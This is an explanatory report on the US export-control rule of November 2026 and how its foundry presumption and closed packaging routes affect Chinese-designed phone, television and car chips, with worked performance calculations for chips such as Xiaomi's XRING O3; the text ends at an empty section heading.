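# How the US chip rule of November 2026 affects Chinese smartphone, TV and car chips

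## How Chinese-designed chips come under US export law

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of powerful computer chips to China, mainly to limit the computing power available there for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, has revised these restrictions several times, most recently in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS presented the rule as a control on Chinese companies' use of AI data centers abroad, but part of it concerns the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The press soon reported that two of these manufacturers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, had paused some shipments, and that chips for Xiaomi and Oppo phones, for televisions and for cars were at risk.

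US export law can apply to a phone processor even if it is designed in Beijing and made in Taiwan. The way such a chip is developed and produced helps explain why.

### From design file to phone

A Chinese phone company that designs the main processor for its own phones but owns no chip factory is known in the trade as a chip designer. It sends a computer file describing the circuit's layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others (BIS uses the term "front-end fabricator"). The foundry builds many copies of the circuit on a thin disc of silicon, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. A bare die is fragile and has no usable connections, so a packaging company mounts it on a base with contacts, encloses it and tests it. Packaging can also combine several dies, or a die and memory, in one unit. BIS calls packaging companies OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor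 assembly and test. TSMC and Samsung, which run foundries, also package chips. The packaged chip then goes to the phone factory, which may be in China, India or Vietnam.

Foundries offer their manufacturing processes in generations called nodes, each named by a length, such as 16, 7 or 3 nanometers. The length is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process, one that fits more transistors into each square millimeter. For foundries, BIS counts a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) as advanced if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a smaller one, or if it has non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it.

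A foundry knows which node it used and how large a chip's die is, but it may know rather little about what the chip can do. BIS described this problem in its foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). Contracts can bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file. If the customer takes its dies to an outside packaging company, dies that looked modest at the foundry can end up in a product that exceeds the legal limits. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical", because it had seen Chinese buyers work through intermediaries and shell companies.

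### Why US law applies in Taiwan

BIS has power over items that are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes in this category everything located in the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and certain goods made abroad with American technology. The last group is the one that matters for a Taiwanese foundry. Lawyers call the provision that covers it the foreign direct product rule, although there are several such rules for different goods and buyers.

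A foreign-made item can come under US law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It can also come under US law if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is such a direct product. The regulations define a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine can be enough, even one built outside the United States from US technology. BIS considers it impossible to make advanced-node chips without US technology, software and tools, which means that practically every advanced chip meets this half of the test.

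BIS defines each of its direct product rules by the technology used, the resulting product, and the destination or buyer. The rule for advanced computing covers chips described in entry 3A090 of the US control list and computers that contain them. It applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an international law firm, notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

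For the phone processor this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Classification settles whether the chip needs a licence, and it also settles whether this direct product rule applies in the first place. If the processor falls under 3A090, US law governs its journey from Taiwan to the phone factory. If it does not, then no quantity of American machinery in the foundry brings it under the advanced-computing rule. (A separate and broader direct product rule applies to certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of firms that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. BIS put 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced computing chips under it in October 2023.)

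The regulations state explicitly that goods can be subject to US jurisdiction without needing a licence. Where a licence is required, the company shipping the goods, here the foundry or the packaging company, must apply to BIS and wait for approval before the goods move. BIS may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and it publishes its review policy for each kind of application. That policy can change while the licence requirement stays in place. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. A licence requirement is therefore less restrictive than a ban, though the wait may matter nearly as much to a phone maker with a launch date.

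### When a chip counts as an AI chip

Entry 3A090 has three paragraphs. The first, 3A090.a, describes the most powerful data-center AI chips; 3A090.b covers a weaker band below them, and 3A090.c high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to AI processors. A chip meets the thresholds of 3A090.a in either of two ways:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

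TPP is a measure that BIS devised to compare chips which do arithmetic at different levels of precision:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of this step. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In practice, the result is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which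 comes to 600 × 8 = 4,800, exactly the threshold. A chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers gets the same result. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some datasheets quote a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS uses the ordinary dense figure.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a performance density of at least 5.92 if that area is about 270 square millimeters or less. The density test covers chips that are individually weaker but efficient for their size. After the first controls of 2022, BIS learned that some chips they didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as the chips they did, and it rewrote the entry in October 2023 (BIS, 2023).

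The controls on a chip depend on its intended use as well as its computing power. Under a note to the entry, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if it is not "designed or marketed" for data centers. If such a chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more, it stays on the list, but its exporter may be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without an individual licence under certain conditions.

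| Chip | For data centers | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Under 3A090.a | Under 3A090.a, but licence exceptions may be available |
| TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Under 3A090.a | Outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b |
| TPP below 1,600 | Outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b | Outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

The thresholds alone would put a phone processor under 3A090.a only if it performed at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These thresholds are from the entry as BIS published it in January 2025. A month later, BIS (2025) corrected the entry's table of licence requirements. The rule of November 2026 amends the control list again, so a company classifying a chip now has to use the amended entry.

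Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced-node logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise by a route that BIS accepts. A customer's statement that it is a phone chip is generally not enough. BIS also added a reference to this presumption to the advanced-computing direct product rule, so a foundry that cannot overcome the presumption has to treat the chip as a controlled AI chip under US jurisdiction.

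### Where the chip goes and who owns the buyer

US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so BIS's texts repeatedly refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

Advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or has an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are shipped. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement just by taking delivery in another country. Parentage already mattered under the October 2023 rule, whose licensing policy generally presumed approval for buyers outside D:5 and Macau, but not for those with a Chinese parent. BIS was concerned about evasion and cited reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

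Under the foundry provisions of the November 2026 rule, how a foundry can clear a chip depends on where the chip's designer is located or where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese phone company therefore gains nothing by moving its design team to Singapore or its handset assembly to India. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, 이 (2026) reported that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 also warned that it would affect Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

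### The rule of November 2026

The rule is titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). BIS released it on 16 November, although the press release is dated the 15th, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but BIS may still revise it in response to comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027.

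The rule has four parts. The first requires a licence for advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equal to 2,500 chips with a TPP of exactly 4,800 each. The second adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but excludes companies with a US headquarters or parent. The third gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced-node logic chips. The fourth formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

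The rule's original text hardly mentions artificial intelligence because an executive order has replaced the term with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official use. BIS therefore writes "advanced SI semiconductors" where nearly everyone else writes "AI chips". Only the wording has changed, and a phone processor does not legally become "super-intelligent" just because it contains a small neural-network unit.

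Remote access was plainly the rule's main target. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces the gap to 2009, when BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one abroad. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the new rule entirely as a way to close that gap and did not mention foundries. Yet the effect on phone, television and car chips comes only from the rule's third part. The first part covers chips going into data centers. The second could affect a phone chip only if the chip already counted as an advanced AI chip, and for a foundry, whether it counts again depends on the presumption.

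A phone chip may be held up because the foundry needs a licence or because the foundry is unsure whether it needs one. A company or trade group raised the second possibility when commenting on the 2022 controls, telling BIS that firms without deep expertise might "over-comply" and restrict legitimate trade out of caution. BIS did not accept that its rules were too complex for most people to follow, though it simplified some of them. In reply to a related complaint, it said it meant the controls to be as focused as possible. The reports of paused shipments put that aim in doubt, because they raise the question of whether a control aimed at AI computing can stop a chip meant for a phone, a television or a car.

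## What the rules say about chips that are not for AI

When a foundry has made phone processors for a Chinese customer, its legal check starts with the manufacturing process rather than the chips' purpose or speed. If the process is advanced enough, the foundry must assume that they are data-center AI chips, and the rest of the check concerns whose word can rebut that assumption. BIS introduced this procedure in January 2025. In November 2026 it kept the assumption but, according to the most detailed account available, removed the only two ways Chinese designers could rebut it.

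### The assumption a foundry starts from

BIS's January 2025 foundry rule applies to what it calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". A logic chip is in this class if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, even if it has older, flat transistors. A chip with upright transistors is in the class at any node, whatever the foundry calls the process. BIS tied the 16/14 nm threshold to a chart in an industry document, the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

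The definition applies regardless of a chip's speed or use. A 16 nm chip that decodes video in a television meets it, and so does a 3 nm chip that trains language models.

The presumption in Note 1 to entry 3A090.a covers a chip's intended use as well as its computing power. A foundry bound by it must presume that the chip is "designed or marketed for datacenters", so it can't use the exclusion for chips not meant for data centers. Without this part of the presumption, the exclusion would free any phone processor with a TPP below 4,800.

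The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. Phone companies and distributors classify the processors they hold by the chips' actual capabilities. BIS also exempted items that the control list classifies as certain computers and related equipment, and it expected the change to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packaging company. These shipments are a small part of the supply chain, but a chip must go through this stage before it reaches a phone. US rules also cover transfers within a single country, so the presumption can apply when a Taiwanese foundry sends dies to a packaging plant in Taiwan.

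### How a foundry could clear a chip in 2025

Note 1 contained three ways around the presumption. BIS wrote that it was providing them to exclude "the substantial number of low-risk transactions potentially captured" by a test based on the node.

One way a foundry may clear a chip is to rely on a datasheet or other statement from an approved or authorized designer showing that the chip's TPP and performance density fall below the 3A090.a thresholds. This is the only place in the note where a chip's actual computing power helps the foundry clear it.

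An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted and listed. The first list had 33 designers, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Nvidia and Tesla, but none were Chinese. To apply, a designer tells BIS about its ownership, its ties to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design. It also agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several US agencies decides, and a refusal does not by itself create a new licence requirement.

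Authorized status is a stopgap for designers that are not on the list. It is open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that BIS regards as dependable on export controls (groups A:1 and A:5), provided that neither the company nor its ultimate parent is located in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The designer must also give the foundry information for its quarterly report to BIS, including which chips the designer bought and how many. The report comes with a vetting form that lists warning signs: the customer has no website, its telephone number has the wrong country code, it is paying more than the market price, or a company in its corporate family is headquartered in China. A warning sign does not disqualify the customer, but the foundry must resolve it before going ahead.

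Under the original timetable, every designer that met these conditions counted as authorized until 13 April 2026. After that date, only those that had also applied for approved status would count, for 180 days after they applied. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the requests. Designers apply by requesting an advisory opinion, and in its paperwork estimates BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more of these requests and 20 more approved designers. If the November rule did not change this timetable, a designer that applies on 31 December will remain authorized until 29 June 2027.

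The note's other two routes, as BIS wrote them in 2025, did not depend on who the designer was, which is why they mattered to Chinese companies. Both replaced the designer's word with that of the company that packaged the chip:

- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than a set number of transistors.
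- A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

BIS listed 24 approved packaging companies, including the large specialists ASE and Amkor, as well as TSMC and Samsung. It restricts where packaging takes place only when the foundry does the packaging. It vetted the approved companies itself, and considered only those headquartered outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A Chinese designer that used a Chinese packaging company therefore had no way to clear its chips even in 2025. According to 이, the main users of the two packaging routes were small and medium-sized designers without approved status.

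The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, and it applies whether or not the package contains high-bandwidth memory. BIS also scheduled higher limits for packages without such memory:

| Shipment completed | Package with high-bandwidth memory | Package without it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
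| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 is in the note itself, which gives 35 billion for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the note lowers the limit to 30 billion again in 2028, which was very likely unintended.

Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry takes the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter and multiplies it by the area of the die:

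approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

On a process that fits 200 million transistors into a square millimeter, for example, a die reaches 30 billion at 150 square millimeters. BIS acknowledged that this method may overstate the count considerably, because real designs don't pack transistors as tightly as the process allows everywhere on the die. A chip that passes on this estimate would therefore also pass on its true count. For borderline cases, the foundry or packaging company may run standard design software on the layout file to get a closer estimate.

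The transistor limit applies to the whole package. The company making the attestation adds up the transistors in all the package's advanced logic dies, leaving out memory and any logic made with flat transistors on older processes. Two dies of 20 billion transistors each would exceed the limit if they shared a package, though each would pass in its own.

The last paragraph of Note 1, as BIS published it in January 2025, misstates this test. Read literally, it would make foundries presume that packages with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are AI chips. BIS's explanation, published with the note, refers instead to packages "exceeding the applicable number of transistors", which is the only reading that makes sense of the rest.

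### What changed in November 2026

In its summary of the November rule, BIS states that the amendments "reduce the number of pathways" for designers located in places where advanced AI chips need a licence, but does not say which pathways. 이 gives the fullest account, reporting that foundries can no longer use either packaging route if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in certain countries. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and the five countries to which the rule extends licensing, including Singapore. Only the route through an approved or authorized designer remains.

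For a designer headquartered in China, the position before and after is as follows:

| Way to ship an advanced-node logic chip | From January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from an approved designer | Closed | Closed |
| Figures from an authorized designer | Closed | Closed |
| Foundry packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Open below 30 billion | Closed |
| Approved company packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Open below 30 billion | Closed |
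| Individual licence from BIS | Possible | Possible |

The routes in the first two rows were closed to Chinese companies from the start. In 2025 BIS barred companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau from the approved list, because it said they might come under "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. The conditions for authorized status exclude the same companies. The 31 December deadline therefore doesn't help a Chinese phone company, because neither it nor its subsidiary in Singapore can make a valid application before or after that date. The November rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains this bar, but relaxing the bar would contradict what BIS has written about the rule's purpose.

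A Singaporean-owned designer has also lost the packaging routes, but it can still ask BIS to vet it for approved status because the 2025 bar on that status does not cover Singapore. A Taiwanese designer with no Chinese parent keeps the packaging routes and may also qualify as authorized.

The Chinese designer's remaining option is a licence, which bears on a disagreement between accounts of the rule. Drawing on reports in the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia, Faisal (2026) writes in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* that the new rules scrap an exemption that let chipmakers argue that a chip was designed for non-AI uses such as smartphones. But Morrison Foerster writes that BIS "narrowed" the options for overcoming the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized.

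Morrison Foerster's word accurately describes the rule as a whole, since designers in many countries keep all the routes they had. Faisal is right about the effect on Chinese designers but wrong about what BIS removed. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption by showing, through a company that BIS trusted, that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Showing that the chip was for a phone was not enough. If a phone chip passed the transistor test, its designer may well have thought of the test as an exemption for phone chips, and losing it has much the same effect as losing such an exemption. The details of which routes closed come only from 이, but the summaries by BIS and Morrison Foerster, which give only the direction of the change, are consistent with that account.

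Since January 2025, chip factories have not been allowed to assume a design's performance from the specifications their customer provides if that customer is neither approved nor authorized. The November 2026 rule adds that a trusted packaging company's transistor count can no longer take the place of those specifications if the customer is Chinese. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes the older restriction as new.

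### Which shipments now need a licence

Put in order, the check that a foundry or packaging company has to make before it ships a chip looks like this:

1. Is it a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors? If not, the presumption does not apply, and the ordinary thresholds decide.
2. Has an approved or authorized designer supplied figures that put the chip outside 3A090.a? If so, the presumption falls away.
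3. Is the designer located in one of the countries that 이 lists, or does it have its ultimate parent there? If not, the company can still clear the chip with a transistor count.
4. If nothing has cleared the chip, would a 3A090.a chip need a licence for this destination and this recipient?

The last step matters because the presumption only classifies a chip and does not itself forbid anything. In January 2025, BIS tied the presumption to a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. With that rule gone, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, alongside the new requirement for the five additional countries. The requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company still applies wherever the goods are going.

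These requirements cover nearly every ordinary shipment of a Chinese designer's advanced-node chips. The foundry needs a licence to send them to the designer in Shenzhen, to the designer's subsidiary in another country, or to a packaging plant in Malaysia that is not American-owned. It is less clear whether a Taiwanese foundry needs one to send them to an independent Taiwanese packaging company, since neither party is Chinese. But BIS describes the existing requirement as covering shipments "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and that wording should include this transfer.

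Licence exceptions do not help either. In BIS's January 2025 control list, the exceptions NAC and ACA are available for 3A090.a chips only if the chips are not for data centers, and the foundry must presume that these chips are. Another exception, ACM, allows shipments for development, production or storage, and the November rule retains it. In January 2025, however, BIS limited it for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers, and it excludes recipients with a Chinese headquarters or parent. As a result, a gaming graphics chip that actually exceeds a TPP of 4,800 may qualify for an exception when its seller exports it, while a much weaker phone processor does not qualify when the foundry ships it.

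A Chinese designer can avoid the presumption by moving to an older process. A 28 nm logic chip with flat transistors is not an advanced logic chip under the definition, so the foundry may judge it by its actual performance. The designer would have to redesign the chip and accept fewer transistors in the same area, which may be easier for a maker of television chips than for a maker of flagship phones.

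The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) suggests that TSMC is applying roughly the same limit. According to the newspaper's sources, the foundry will halt some work at 16 nm and below unless customers obtain US licences, and Chinese designers will mostly be limited to 28 nm and 40 nm processes. The legal text does not let the foundry exempt a Chinese designer's advanced-node chip because it is less powerful. The halt may cover only some work because TSMC is sorting customers by parent company, as the law requires. TSMC may also have chosen to halt AI chips first and deal with the rest later.

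If a foundry paused shipments in the first week, it may have needed a licence, or it may only have been checking whether it did. The regulations set out what a foundry must be able to prove, but they don't show how it establishes who ultimately owns a customer, how long it holds a shipment while it finds out, or whether its lawyers prefer to stop goods that it could legally send. The timing gave foundries some reason for caution. In 2025 BIS allowed fifteen days between the date its foundry rule took effect and the date companies had to comply. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way.

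### Why BIS judges chips by node and transistor count

Before 2025, BIS relied on warning signs. From October 2023, a foundry had to treat an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a "red flag". It had to investigate and, if it could not resolve its doubts, consult BIS or apply for a licence. An order for a product with fewer transistors did not raise this flag.

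BIS came to think that this relied too much on customers' honesty. It had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and the warning sign did not help foundries check what customers told them about those chips. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and leave the rest to an outside packaging company. Foundries can do little to check a design's performance themselves, so BIS wanted measures that nobody could misstate to them. A foundry knows its own node, which BIS called "immediately verifiable", and can determine the transistor count with the packaging company.

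This is hard to fault as an argument about evidence, because a customer can lie to TSMC about what a chip does, but TSMC knows which of its own production lines made it. The shift from a red flag to a presumption also follows, since a duty to ask customers more questions won't achieve much if they are willing to lie.

The objection to BIS's approach is that a chip's node is easy to verify but does not reliably show whether the chip is suited to AI. Morales points out that the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes are a decade old. Manufacturers use them, and newer ones, for many products that nobody would put in a data center. A node describes how finely a factory can build, not how large a chip is, how much of it does the arithmetic that neural networks need, or how fast it runs.

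This objection is weaker against the January 2025 rule than it seems. Suppose a 16 nm process fits 30 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die would need 1,000 square millimeters to reach 30 billion, which is more than a foundry can normally print in one exposure. Practically every single-die chip from that generation would therefore have passed the transistor test, as long as a company that BIS trusted packaged it. The node test covered many weak chips, but the transistor test exempted them. Their designers had fewer packaging companies to choose from and some paperwork to do, but they kept access to the factories.

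For Chinese designers, the November rule removes the transistor count but keeps the node test. Even if a foundry proves that a chip is small and that a trusted company packaged it in Taiwan, it must still presume that the chip is for an AI data center. The objection seems right here, because the two proxies worked together, and the node test was never meant to separate strong chips from weak ones on its own.

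BIS had reason not to trust the transistor count completely, because it can also let an advanced AI chip through. Take a data-center chip with a die of 290 square millimeters, made on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter. It has 29 billion transistors, which is below the limit. If it performs 215 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 1,720 and its performance density is about 5.93, so 3A090.a covers it. In 2025 BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but the limit does not rule it out. One account of what the amendment is meant to prevent describes Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia exploiting this gap by keeping each chip's transistor count under the limit, but it does not establish how often anyone had done so.

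Even so, it is not obvious why the count had to be abandoned. A lower limit for Chinese designers would have caught the chip in the example and still cleared smaller ones. A determined buyer might then use more and smaller chips, but that objection also applies to the thresholds in 3A090.a, which does not cover a chip with a TPP below 1,600, however many of them a buyer wires together.

The better explanation is probably that BIS now wants to oversee companies as well as sort chips. In its summary of the November rule, BIS writes that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. If that is the aim, the rule covers these companies' weaker chips on purpose, because BIS wants to see those orders too. The drawback is that a 16 nm television chip and a 3 nm AI accelerator from the same Chinese designer now face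 the same presumption, and the difference between them can help the designer only after the foundry has applied for a licence.

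## How phone, TV and car chips measure against the rules

Chip designers' published specifications show that the presumption covers chips with widely different performance. A typical television processor has perhaps a hundredth of the processing performance at which BIS would count it as an AI chip without the presumption. Xiaomi's newest phone processor is almost exactly at one of the thresholds in 3A090.a. The processors that steer Chinese cars may exceed the highest threshold, in which case they would be controlled even without the presumption.

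### Xiaomi's phone processors

Xiaomi, headquartered in Beijing, returned to designing flagship phone processors in 2025 with the XRING O1. TSMC makes the chip on N3E, one of its 3 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring O1 Forges a New Path in Flagship Silicon* (2025). It has 19 billion transistors, according to Sohail's *Xiaomi’s XRING 01 Goes Official As Company’s First Custom 3nm SoC*, and a die area of 114.7 square millimeters, according to the hardware review site Notebookcheck.

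The O3 followed in August 2026. Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi launches XRing O3, claims it is the fastest smartphone SoC* describes a 133-square-millimeter die with 24 billion transistors, made on N3P, a newer TSMC 3 nm process. Like other phone processors, the O3 is a system-on-chip, a single die that holds the general-purpose cores, the graphics processor, the camera electronics and a neural processing unit (NPU), which does most of the AI arithmetic.

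Xiaomi advertises 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for this NPU. The marketing figure has legal weight, because BIS tells companies to calculate a chip's TPP from the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. The other ingredient is the bit length. Notebookcheck reports that the NPU reaches 200 TOPS when it multiplies 8-bit activations (the data passing through a neural network) by 4-bit weights (the network's stored parameters). When the two inputs differ in length, BIS counts the longer one, so the bit length here is 8:

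TPP of the NPU = 200 × 8 = 1,600

performance density = 1,600 ÷ 133 = 12.0

On the second test in 3A090.a, the O3's NPU exactly meets the TPP threshold and has double the threshold density. The whole chip's TPP is a little higher, because BIS adds up all the processing units on a chip. TechSpot lists two matrix accelerators in the O3's main processor, eight neural-network accelerators in its graphics unit, and 3.13 trillion vector operations per second in the NPU.

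That result depends on how Xiaomi counted its 200 TOPS. Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi Xring O3* lists it as an 8-bit figure, which gives the same 1,600. But Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, lists it as a 4-bit figure, which would give the NPU a TPP of only 800. An 8-bit figure would also give 800 if Xiaomi had counted sparse calculations, because skipping zeros doubles the advertised rate and BIS uses the dense rate. The public figures therefore don't show whether the O3 is just over the line or at about half of it.

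For a phone chip, though, the threshold that matters is a TPP of 4,800, because a chip not designed or marketed for data centers falls under 3A090.a only at that level or above. Even on the highest reading, the O3's NPU reaches a third of that. Xiaomi advertised 44 TOPS for the O1's NPU, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of 352, or about 7 percent of the threshold, and a density of about 3. If anyone other than a foundry or a packaging company classifies these two chips, both are outside the entry.

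The O1 and O3 are off the list for different reasons, however. The O1 is too weak to be a controlled chip, whatever Xiaomi built it for. On the 8-bit reading, the O3 is off the list only because of its purpose, and it would be controlled if Xiaomi sold it for servers. The foundry must disregard purpose. The presumption is therefore completely wrong about the O1, while for the O3 it is roughly right about computing performance but wrong about use.

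This doesn't make the O3 a good data-center chip. TPP doesn't account for memory, and the O3 can read its memory at no more than 113.8 gigabytes per second. A language model normally has to read all its weights once to produce each word fragment (a token). A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, so the O3 could produce at most about 28 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its NPU is. Memory in data-center accelerators is many times faster. The density test also gives phone chips high scores, which BIS probably didn't intend, because it divides by die area and phone designers use the newest processes and keep their dies small to save power and money.

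### What November changed for the O3

Before 19 November, TSMC could have cleared a suitably packaged O3 by its transistor count, since 24 billion is below the limit of 30 billion. But the chip might have failed the quick estimate from die area. The O3 measures 133 square millimeters, so the estimate reaches 30 billion if the process can fit about 226 million transistors into each square millimeter. The O3 actually has about 180 million per square millimeter. If TSMC rates N3P above 226 million, it would have had to count the transistors from the design file instead.

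Xiaomi's transistor count rose by about a quarter from the O1 to the O3, so the O1 was further below the limit. Another rise of that size would bring the count to 30 billion, which might have left a successor to the O3 with no room to spare, though the higher limit planned for 2027 would have helped.

The Japanese phone site すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026) agrees with 이 on which routes the November rule closed, and cites the published rule. On this account, no property of the O3 can now exempt it from the licence requirement at the foundry. TSMC would need a licence even if Xiaomi halved or removed the NPU, because the O3 would still be a 3 nm logic chip from a company headquartered in Beijing.

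### The missing Oppo chip

Press reports usually mention Oppo alongside Xiaomi, but Oppo's case is harder to test. Oppo closed its chip design unit, Zeku, in 2023, before it had released a main processor for phones. The best-known chip from that period is the MariSilicon X, an image processor that TSMC made at 6 nm. すまほん!! writes that TSMC makes phone chips for Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo, another Chinese phone maker, and that production of these chips could be delayed, but it names only Xiaomi's chip.

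The reports could mean that Oppo still orders a small companion chip, for the camera or for charging, which would come under the presumption if its process is advanced enough. Oppo may also have resumed work on a processor without announcing it. Or the people who spoke to reporters may have meant phone chips made for Oppo by MediaTek or Qualcomm, in which case Oppo is not the designer and the closed routes don't apply to it. One of the two best-known examples of the rule's reach would then be a mistake. Only an order from Oppo as designer would show otherwise, and the only evidence of one so far is the company's name in a list.

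### Television chips

Amlogic, a Shanghai company, designs processors for streaming boxes and smart televisions. It has used TSMC's 12 nm process for years and, more recently, a 6 nm process. Both are below 16/14 nm, so Amlogic's chips on these processes count as advanced logic chips under BIS's definition. The 12 nm process is a refinement of the 16 nm process rather than a new generation, and it uses the same upright transistors.

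Most of a TV chip decodes video, scales pictures and runs menus. If it has an NPU, the NPU does light work such as sharpening images or recognising speech. If the NPU performed 5 TOPS at 8 bits, which is high for a television, the chip's TPP would be 40, less than one percent of the 4,800 that would make it a controlled chip. Even if a company marketed it for data centers, it would need forty times the performance to reach the lower threshold of 1,600.

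Morales's complaint about old nodes is strongest for television chips. A 12 nm television processor has little in common with an AI accelerator beyond the type of transistor. Its small die holds far fewer than 30 billion transistors, so clearing it used to be a formality, but the November rule now requires a licence application.

### Chips for the dashboard

A modern car may contain dozens of chips, but two do most of the heavy computing. The cockpit chip runs the dashboard displays, navigation and voice control, and is essentially a phone processor built to withstand heat and last longer. The driver-assistance chip uses data from the cameras and other sensors to calculate how the car should steer and brake.

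SiEngine, a company in Wuhan, designs the SE1000 cockpit chip. It has 8.8 billion transistors, is made on TSMC's 7 nm process and performs 8 TOPS at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore 8 × 8 = 64, about 1/75 of the 4,800 threshold. Like the television processor, it would easily have passed the transistor test. Cockpit chips therefore belong with phone and television chips, although headlines group them with other "automotive chips" that have very little in common with them.

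### Driver-assistance chips

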